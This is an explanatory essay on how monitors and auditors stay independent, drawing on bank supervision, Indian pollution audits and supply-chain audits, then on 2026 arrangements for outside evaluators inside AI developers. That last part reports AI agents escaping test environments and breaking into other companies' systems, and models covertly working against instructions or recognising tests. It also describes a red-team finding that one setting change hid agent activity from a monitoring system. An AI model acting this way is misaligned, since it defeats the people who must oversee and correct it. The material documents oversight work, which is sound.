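The most obvious objection is that Texas and Louisiana depended on oil, which was going through a boom and bust. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore tried several narrower comparisons:

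- An earlier version of the paper by Kandrac and Schlusche matched each of 167 associations in the district with a similar one elsewhere, and the effect was about the same size.
- Associations in Arkansas, which produced little oil, took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which also produced little but belonged to a different district.
- Associations in Texas did not respond more strongly than others in the district.
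- Commercial banks in the same district, which had different supervisors, showed no such increase.

The comparison with commercial banks is the most persuasive because those banks faced the same local economy and could have made the same loans. A shock that hit only savings associations in this district could still have produced the pattern, but it would have had to begin when the supervisors left and fade when their replacements arrived, since the extra risk-taking stopped growing in early 1986.

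The associations also grew 15% to 21% faster than those elsewhere and hid their weakness with accounting devices, such as deferring losses and counting goodwill. With these devices, their reported capital, which protects a lender against losses, rose slightly as a share of assets. Excluding them, capital fell by about 1% of assets, at a time when many associations had very little to spare.

Kandrac and Schlusche calculate that the extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30%, causing about 24 additional failures and costing the insurance fund $5.4 billion. They inferred these failures from the link between risky investments and failure in other districts, rather than observing them directly. The total also appears to cover all of the nearly 500 associations, although the study of risk-taking included only the federally chartered ones. The evidence that supervision restrained risky lending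 is therefore stronger than the estimate of how many associations it would have saved.

Of the arrangements compared earlier, the worst was for overseers to leave while support continued. The savings associations were in much the same position, because they lost their supervisors but kept their deposit insurance.

### Banks that get more attention

The Little Rock office lost nearly all its supervisors, so its case doesn't show whether adding supervisors to a bank that already has some makes a difference. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, tested this using the fact that each of the Federal Reserve's 12 regional branches pays special attention to the largest banks in its own district. A bank that ranks third in a district of small lenders might be no bigger than one that ranks fifteenth in New York, but it gets more of its supervisors' time.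 According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, supervisors spend 15% to 50% more hours on a bank in its district's top five than on one of similar size outside it.

Hirtle and colleagues matched top-ranked banks with similar banks in other districts. The top-ranked banks' share of bad loans was about 15% to 25% lower, for example 1.5% to 1.7% of lending instead of 2%. Their earnings were also steadier, especially in downturns. They were no less profitable and did not grow noticeably more slowly.

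This is weaker evidence than the office move, because being one of the biggest banks in a region may bring other advantages, such as first choice of borrowers. Hirtle and colleagues tried to adjust for this but acknowledge they could not rule it out. They also don't know what the supervisors did with the extra hours. The bank's own risk managers may have won more arguments when a supervisor was likely to ask about the outcome.

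*The death of a regulator*, by Granja and Leuz, found that savings institutions increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10% when the government abolished their lenient supervisor and moved them to a stricter one. This contradicts banks' frequent complaint that strict supervision restricts lending. More supervision does not always help, however, because examiners can become deferential to the banks they watch, a problem the next section examines.

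### Entry and punishment

Police monitors and bank supervisors can enter uninvited, because a court order lets the monitors into a police department and banks have to accept examination as a condition of doing business. Outsiders who work with foreign armies are in a much weaker position because the host can shut them out, as Guatemala and Congo did.

Inspectors with a right of entry also depend less on trust, because they can open the files themselves. The 250 officials who arrived in Dallas in 1986 knew almost nothing about the associations they inspected, yet they filed more than 500 criminal referrals, and the growth in risky lending stopped. People who favour keeping advisers inside armies often stress the years it takes to build relationships, and a friendly adviser may still learn things that an inspector would miss.

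Punishment matters as much as detection. A guard who is thinking of beating a prisoner faces an expected penalty of q × s × F, where q is the chance that someone outside finds out, s is the chance that he is then punished, and F is the severity of the punishment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors raise q from 10% to 40%. If the authorities punish half of the beatings that come to light, his chance of punishment rises from 5% to 20%. If they punish one in fifty, it rises from 0.2% to 0.8%, a risk he can mostly ignore. Georgia's prison inspectors were in roughly the second situation until the videos appeared.

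Bank supervisors can raise the penalty in stages. According to Hirtle and colleagues, they usually begin with a confidential notice that tells the bank what to fix and by when. If the bank does not act, they can make the criticism public, limit its growth, dividends or mergers, and fine it. Early penalties are small enough that banks believe supervisors will impose them, and each one makes the next more credible. Ross and Dalton wanted something similar for foreign armies, but with rewards instead of penalties.

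When the office moved, the district lost both the supervisors' scrutiny and their power to demand changes, so the move cannot show how much of their effect came from each. Most of the federal examiners, who could report problems but not order anyone to fix them, stayed on after the move. The associations took greater risks anyway, though examinations had also become shorter and less frequent.

Foreign armies do not answer to an American judge or need a licence from the Federal Reserve. A patron could come closest to that kind of power by making weapons conditional on access for inspectors, with no waiver like the one used for Egypt. It would also have to stop deliveries when the army shuts inspectors out.

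## Whether monitors lose independence over time

A right of entry is of little use if the monitor becomes reluctant to report what she finds. In El Salvador, Major Buckland's closeness to the army let him learn who was behind the Jesuit murders, but it may also have made him slower to report what he knew.

People who favour a sustained presence expect monitors to learn more each year. Critics expect capture, meaning that monitors come to serve the interests of the organisation they oversee. Both can happen to the same person, so much depends on which happens faster and whether the terms of the job can slow capture.

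### Routes to capture

Payment is the most direct way for a monitor to lose independence. If a factory pays its own auditor, the auditor may lose next year's contract by writing a critical report, and other factories may avoid an audit firm known to be strict. Many credit-rating agencies have the same problem, because they charge the companies whose debt they rate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

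A monitor on a public salary may still hope for a job with the organisation she inspects. A bank examiner could go easy on a bank that might hire her, or she could try to impress it with her skill at finding problems. To learn which is more common, a regulator would need to know where its examiners work after they leave. In 2017 the Federal Reserve had policies on this "revolving door" but did not systematically collect the employment data it needed to apply them, according to CU Times' *GAO Releases First Regulatory Capture Report NCUA Report to Follow* (2017).

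Monitors also rely on the organisation for much of their information. Its staff can volunteer problems or answer only what they are asked, so a monitor who wants them to keep volunteering information has a reason to be gentle. The Red Cross makes this bargain openly when it promises governments confidentiality. Staff can also arrange what a visitor sees. In the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors schedule their visits in advance, so a factory can run its pollution controls just for the visit.

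Monitors who work beside bankers or soldiers every day may come to share their view of problems. This is hard to detect, because a monitor who agrees with them may have been persuaded by good reasons. An adviser who thinks a brigade commander is doing his best in a difficult war could be right. Some researchers argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, changing who pays them would do little to fix the problem.

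### Factories that chose their own auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested whether changing auditors' incentives would help in Gujarat, which had three of India's five most polluted rivers. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

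The court had foreseen the conflict of interest, so the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so an auditor who did all the work at the average price would have lost about 16,000. Some auditors and plants said that a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300.

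Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly moved about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The other plants went on choosing their auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
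- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits are known as back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants were over the limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors also reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range.

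The back-checks found that the true readings were widely spread, which ruled out the possibility that honest auditors had reported this cluster because plants cleaned up just enough to pass. Auditors also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, probably because it was cheaper to write down a safe number than to measure.

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the new system did more than attract honest firms. The result is also evidence that auditors can be impartial, although these auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant and had little time to grow close to its managers.

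### Why honest reports reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged a separate survey of pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly either, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. Honest auditors raised the chance of detection for all plants, but plants changed their behaviour mainly where severe punishment was also likely.

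The size of the drop in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. Part of the drop comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its start date. Auditors may also have become more accurate at plants under the old system after a back-check at one of those plants, though the evidence is tentative.

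The changes may well depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If back-checks were the only change, a plant could still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring them. Duflo and colleagues also warn that two years may be too short to judge the system, because the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

A second team would find it harder to check a monitor's work in armies and prisons than in factories. It can sample a factory's wastewater outlet again ten days later, but by then a prisoner's bruises may have faded and witnesses may be afraid to talk. It could still interview a random share of the same prisoners and compare their answers with the first monitor's report.

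### Auditors who return to the same factory

In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, cite the fire as a reason to study what influences such auditors. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company for multinational buyers.

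The study compared different audits of the same supplier, so lasting differences between suppliers could not explain the results. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

| What differed between audits | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the supplier before | 4% fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team's longest-serving member had more experience | More, with diminishing gains |
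| The team's best-trained member had taken one more course | About 2% more |
| The team included both men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |

The effect of returning was small, about one fewer violation for every three audits. Factories also tended to have fewer violations with each successive audit, perhaps because they fixed what earlier auditors had found, but the study adjusted for this.

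A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or she may look where she looked last time and miss new faults. Only the first is capture, but sending a different auditor could help with both. The study had no back-checks, so a lower count of faults does not prove that an audit was worse. An auditor who knew the factory might have left out trivial faults that a newcomer would have written down.

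The finding about payment supports the same conclusion as the Gujarat experiment, but it is weaker evidence. Factories sometimes paid for an audit because they were seeking certification, and they may have tidied up first.

Short and colleagues also found that auditors with more experience recorded more violations, while those with more experience of the particular factory recorded fewer. This suggests that rotation has less of a drawback than it might seem, because an auditing company can keep its veterans and send them to different factories.

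### Examiners stationed inside banks

Unlike factory auditors, some American bank examiners work inside a single bank for years. In 1997 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired David Beim, a former banker, to suggest improvements to its examinations, and he recommended replacing the single year-end examination with continuous monitoring. In 2009 the bank's president, William Dudley, asked him to find out why its supervisors had failed to prevent the financial crisis. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported his findings and what happened next.

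Beim and a team of eight senior staff interviewed dozens of employees. His confidential report described examiners who feared contradicting their bosses, and managers whose search for consensus weakened findings. Some staff complained that the examiners stationed at banks controlled their colleagues' access. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, but he refused.

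The friendships that critics of long postings usually worry about take longer than three weeks to form. The remark suggests that new examiners learned deference from their colleagues. If so, moving them to another bank would not have solved the problem, and the New York Fed already tried to move examiners every few years.

Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up, and judging staff partly on their willingness to contradict the boss. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks follow the rules, seemed to be that kind of expert. The New York Fed hired her in October 2011 and stationed her at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations before the Fed dismissed her in May 2012, according to ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*.

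Many of the recordings concern a deal in January 2012. Goldman charged about $40 million to hold some shares belonging to the Spanish bank Santander, which made Santander look better capitalised. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get the New York Fed's agreement. When a Goldman executive said the clause was only for Goldman's benefit, the examiners moved on.

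Banks must by law provide information when the New York Fed asks for it, but the examiners still behaved as if they depended on Goldman's goodwill. One worried that pressing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future.

Factors other than capture could explain their caution. The New York Fed's general counsel had warned Silva against claiming powers it did not have, and nobody had shown that the deal was illegal. Silva was also new to bank supervision and told his team that he had been bitterly disappointed when Goldman hesitated to help rescue Lehman Brothers in 2008, so he seems unlikely to have been won over by years of friendly contact.

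Segarra had a separate dispute with her boss, who spent 40 minutes trying to persuade her to change her finding that Goldman had no policy on conflicts of interest. She refused, and the New York Fed fired her a week later. She sued, claiming retaliation. The New York Fed said it fired her only for her performance, and a judge threw out the case without ruling on the merits. Goldman changed its conflicts policy after the recordings became public.

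The recordings cover one team at one bank, and Segarra made them because she expected events to be disputed. But they fit Beim's finding that pressure often came from an examiner's own managers. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, heard a similar complaint about another bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Examiners at two banks were concerned that FDIC managers changed conclusions without consulting them.

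### How long a monitor should stay

How long a monitor should stay depends on how quickly she learns and how quickly she becomes reluctant to report. In the invented example below, a monitor notices more abuses each year but reports a smaller share of them.

| Year of stay | Abuses noticed, out of 100 | Share reported | Abuses reported that year | Yearly average if she leaves now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
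| 1 | 40 | 95% | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 55 | 90% | 49.5 | 43.8 |
| 3 | 65 | 80% | 52 | 46.5 |
| 4 | 70 | 65% | 45.5 | 46.3 |
| 5 | 72 | 50% | 36 | 44.2 |

If each successor follows the same pattern, replacing the monitor every three years gives the highest average. She would still report more abuses in her fourth year than a newcomer would in their first, so an employer that looked only one year ahead would keep her too long. But if back-checks kept her reporting rate at 80% from the third year onwards, she would report 56 abuses in her fourth year and about 58 in her fifth, and there would be no reason to move her. Better incentives can therefore make long postings safer.

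The studies do not supply real numbers for such a table. Short and colleagues compared auditors who had visited a factory before with those who had not, which is little help in choosing between a three-year limit and a five-year one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where a monitor needs time to learn the organisation, as a financial auditor does. Gujarat's old three-year limit was not enough to keep reports honest, because the next auditor also wanted the plant's business.

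Rotating monitors probably does less harm when they can demand the files, as the officials sent to Dallas could, than when they depend on what their hosts choose to tell them, as advisers to foreign armies do.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

American bank regulators have adopted several safeguards mainly as precautions. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) listed capture among the risks the Federal Reserve might struggle to manage. In its 2024 review, GAO recommended that the FDIC rotate the case managers who help oversee large banks, as other regulators did, to limit close relationships with bank management. It later repeated the recommendation in a letter, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. In 2002, Congress considered mandatory rotation for public companies' auditors, and three former heads of the Securities and Exchange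 Commission supported it, but the final law left it out.

Other precautions address examiners' hopes of later working for the banks they oversee. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* describes how the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which also regulates banks, places extra restrictions on the jobs some of its large-bank staff can take after leaving. A regulator can also check the files of examiners who leave, in case they went easy on a future employer. The FDIC had not fully put such a process in place when GAO reviewed it for *Bank Supervision*.

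| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy pay together | Randomised experiment in Gujarat, with far fewer false reports and some reduction in pollution |
| Accuracy pay alone, or back-checks alone | Suggestive results from the same experiment |
| Payment by the buyer instead of the factory | Comparison of factory audits, with more violations recorded |
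| An auditor new to the site | Comparison of factory audits, with slightly more violations recorded |
| More training for auditors | Comparison of factory audits, with slightly more violations recorded |
| Rotating bank examiners every few years | Common practice, which GAO recommends as a precaution |
| Limits on later jobs, and checks on departing examiners' files | Partly in use, and proposed as precautions |
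| Hiring and rewarding outspoken examiners | Beim's recommendation, with one unhappy example |

The strongest evidence concerns commercial auditors, who are tempted mainly to please the clients who pay them. Prison inspectors and military advisers usually draw a public salary, so hopes of a later job, dependence on the host for information and a shared outlook with the host are likely to influence them more than payment does. Remedies for those problems are mostly untested. Payment is also a concern for evaluators of AI developers, whose arrangements a later section describes.

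Duflo and colleagues tested a system in Gujarat in which plants did not hire their own auditors, and they knew of no other market that worked this way. They estimated the system's gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, its benefits at $7,300. The benefits went mainly to people who lived with the pollution, while the plants lost the freedom to choose a lenient auditor.

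## What outside evaluators inside AI developers may see and publish

The auditors in Gujarat sampled what came out of a factory and needed to know little about what happened inside. Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models in a similar way. A developer gave them access to a nearly finished model over the internet, and they gave it questions and tasks and reported what it could do. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, as it explains in *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

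These tests cover only part of what can go wrong. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that many risks depend on how developers use and control their models internally. Developers have their most capable models write code, run experiments and help train other models. If a company never plans to release a model, outsiders might never test it.

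### Why evaluators asked to come inside

In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let in one evaluator from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For three weeks the evaluator attacked part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. Changing a single setting disguised where an agent's activity came from, which made the system much less likely to check it. The system also had a bug that left work unmonitored when one agent passed it to another. METR said the first flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the model alone could not have revealed that flaw, because it was in the monitoring.

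Outside evaluators also can't easily judge training from the finished model. Charnock and colleagues describe how a model may start covertly working against its instructions partway through training, then stop showing any sign of it. An evaluator could catch the change by testing checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. Models can also learn to recognise tests. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in actual use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access.

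In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first allowed them two days there, and eventually six. They could not query the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Evaluators who already worked in the building could have agreed on access in advance and started sooner. Anthropic and Meta models also reached the internet during tests that summer and got into other companies' systems.

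Developers have a security reason to prefer on-site evaluators to remote ones. Remote access usually means sending credentials over the internet, where attackers may steal them. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. An on-site evaluator can use a company laptop that never leaves the premises.

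An evaluator working on site learns more than a remote one, partly by overhearing things, and could take that information to a rival. Her notes might also be disclosed in court, as when a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting and logging what evaluators open, and making them wait before they join a competitor. They also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the evaluator publishes anything. Such contracts would defeat much of the purpose of outside evaluation, since a developer would have most reason to withdraw when the findings were worst.

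### Promises and minimum conditions

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops, and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to give independent evaluators employee-like access.

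Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what they thought such promises should mean, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories of this open letter included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and, in a personal capacity, staff of several organisations that now evaluate Anthropic or OpenAI. It has five conditions:

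- Evaluators must be independent and keep full editorial control. Developers must not own them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and able to speak to the developer's board. Developers may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a time limit.
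- Developers must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and evaluators need funding that will survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. The only exceptions are for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

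In a paper published on 21 September, Charnock and colleagues pose seven questions for anyone drafting an agreement: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and whom they tell if the developer ignores a serious problem. They propose that evaluators start with the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on what those agents can do, and alignment (whether models do what their developers intend). They want evaluators to be present continuously and to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer should give evaluators a reason whenever it refuses to share something, and evaluators should take unresolved serious concerns to the board or a similar body.

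The paper favours a continuous presence because developers can manipulate the alternatives more easily. A developer that chooses when to invite a review may wait until it expects a good result. If reviews follow a fixed timetable, it can tidy up beforehand, as the factories in Gujarat could. But a continuous presence brings a higher risk of capture, so the paper suggests that colleagues outside the company periodically review the embedded team's findings.

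Apollo Research proposes a less demanding arrangement for developers, in which outsiders would review sensitive records of a training run and publish only their conclusion about whether it had gone wrong. This would make a developer's claims more believable without revealing how it trains its models, but readers would have to trust the reviewer. Apollo thinks many developers need to take part so that evaluators can build expertise in detecting deception and use it at several companies. Pilots could begin with tests that the evaluator writes and the developer runs in parallel with training, to avoid delays.

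On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included independent assessments of their safety controls. Altman had promised more, since a company can commission an independent assessment without giving the assessors the same access as an employee.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The information a company most wants to protect may be what an evaluator needs to explain how risky a model is. On 14 October METR published its own proposals, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. Anthropic, which had become more flexible in the talks, announced its agreement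 with METR the next day.

Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company computers, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. It withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

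Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can redact material from METR's published reports, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

It is less clear how narrow the categories are. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, lists customer data, privileged material and details of model architecture. If that list is complete, METR could write quite freely about how Anthropic trains its models. But Clubic reports that Anthropic also regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, so the categories may be wider than they appear.

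The team works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes the outside review that Charnock and colleagues recommend much harder, because others at METR cannot properly check the team's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can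 dispute in public. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

In a report published on 5 November, METR was able to contradict Anthropic, but Anthropic's redactions left readers unable to check much of the evidence. The report came from a separate arrangement, in which METR analysed data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It also wrote that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. The redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one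 of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up might give others a road map for going faster.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had been much more restrictive during the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. The researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose those redactions on their own.

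On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
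- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR plans to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It will set its own priorities within that run and use checkpoints and records of training and monitoring. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a new assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. In October, METR said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement was "less expansive" than METR's proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

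ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use, which makes it more an adviser than a monitor. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

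### What employees can tell the evaluators

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview. If someone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee is unlikely to complain about her managers on those terms. Similarly, the Salvadoran colonel who told Major Buckland about the Jesuit murders would probably not have done so if Buckland had been required to notify the high command first.

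Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it cannot report that the monitor was off.

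The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a published rumour could do damage. But Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to interview staff because staff know things that nobody has written down. Apollo usually cannot verify these things independently, so OpenAI has the most control over the evidence that interviews are best at providing.

### The terms compared

The table compares the main arrangements, and a dash marks a term that press reports do not mention.

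| Arrangement | Access | Staff interviews | Duration | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of internal risk teams, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Ongoing | No approval needed | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | — | One review | Needs Anthropic's approval | — |
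| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI selects | Four months | Two reports | Confidential information, with Apollo free to explain the effect |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one training run | — | — | Findings, after redaction | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Models and documents that OpenAI approves | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | — | Findings, after redaction | Confidential information |
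| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | — | — | Some findings as work proceeds | Confidential information |

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the open letter's conditions, but it falls short because it makes an exception for a model's architecture, which the letter does not allow. The access largely matches what Charnock and colleagues recommend on access and duration, although the announced terms do not include the quarterly reports they recommend.

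OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the letter's second condition, since it has admitted four organisations with different specialities, while Anthropic has given its fullest access to only one. But each of the four sees only a limited part of the company. They could all miss a serious problem, such as one caused by the interaction between a monitor outside METR's training run and a model that Apollo had not received.

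Apollo's redaction terms are good. OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how much the redactions matter. Charnock and colleagues recommend this, and METR and Redwood could not do as much after the summer pilot. The terms for withholding information from Apollo are looser. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can do so because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and a company could justify withholding a lot on those grounds. Apollo will at least list the questions it could not assess.

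Some of the evaluators may not meet the letter's test of independence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture, which owns Faculty, have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. That looks like the significant business that the letter rules out. Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Press coverage of both companies' agreements mentions no protection against retaliation and no direct route to the board.

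Google, Meta and xAI have done less, and reports up to the end of November describe no embedded evaluators at any of them. Google and Meta did join Anthropic and OpenAI in an exercise that METR ran in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that each of the four developers shared its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them, but also approved what non-public information METR could disclose. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House Accord, and the open letter cites posts by Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about embedding evaluators.

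### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily brought in four credible organisations, but he agreed that they did not have employee-like access. He also noticed that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

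OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can use a set process to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said these assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

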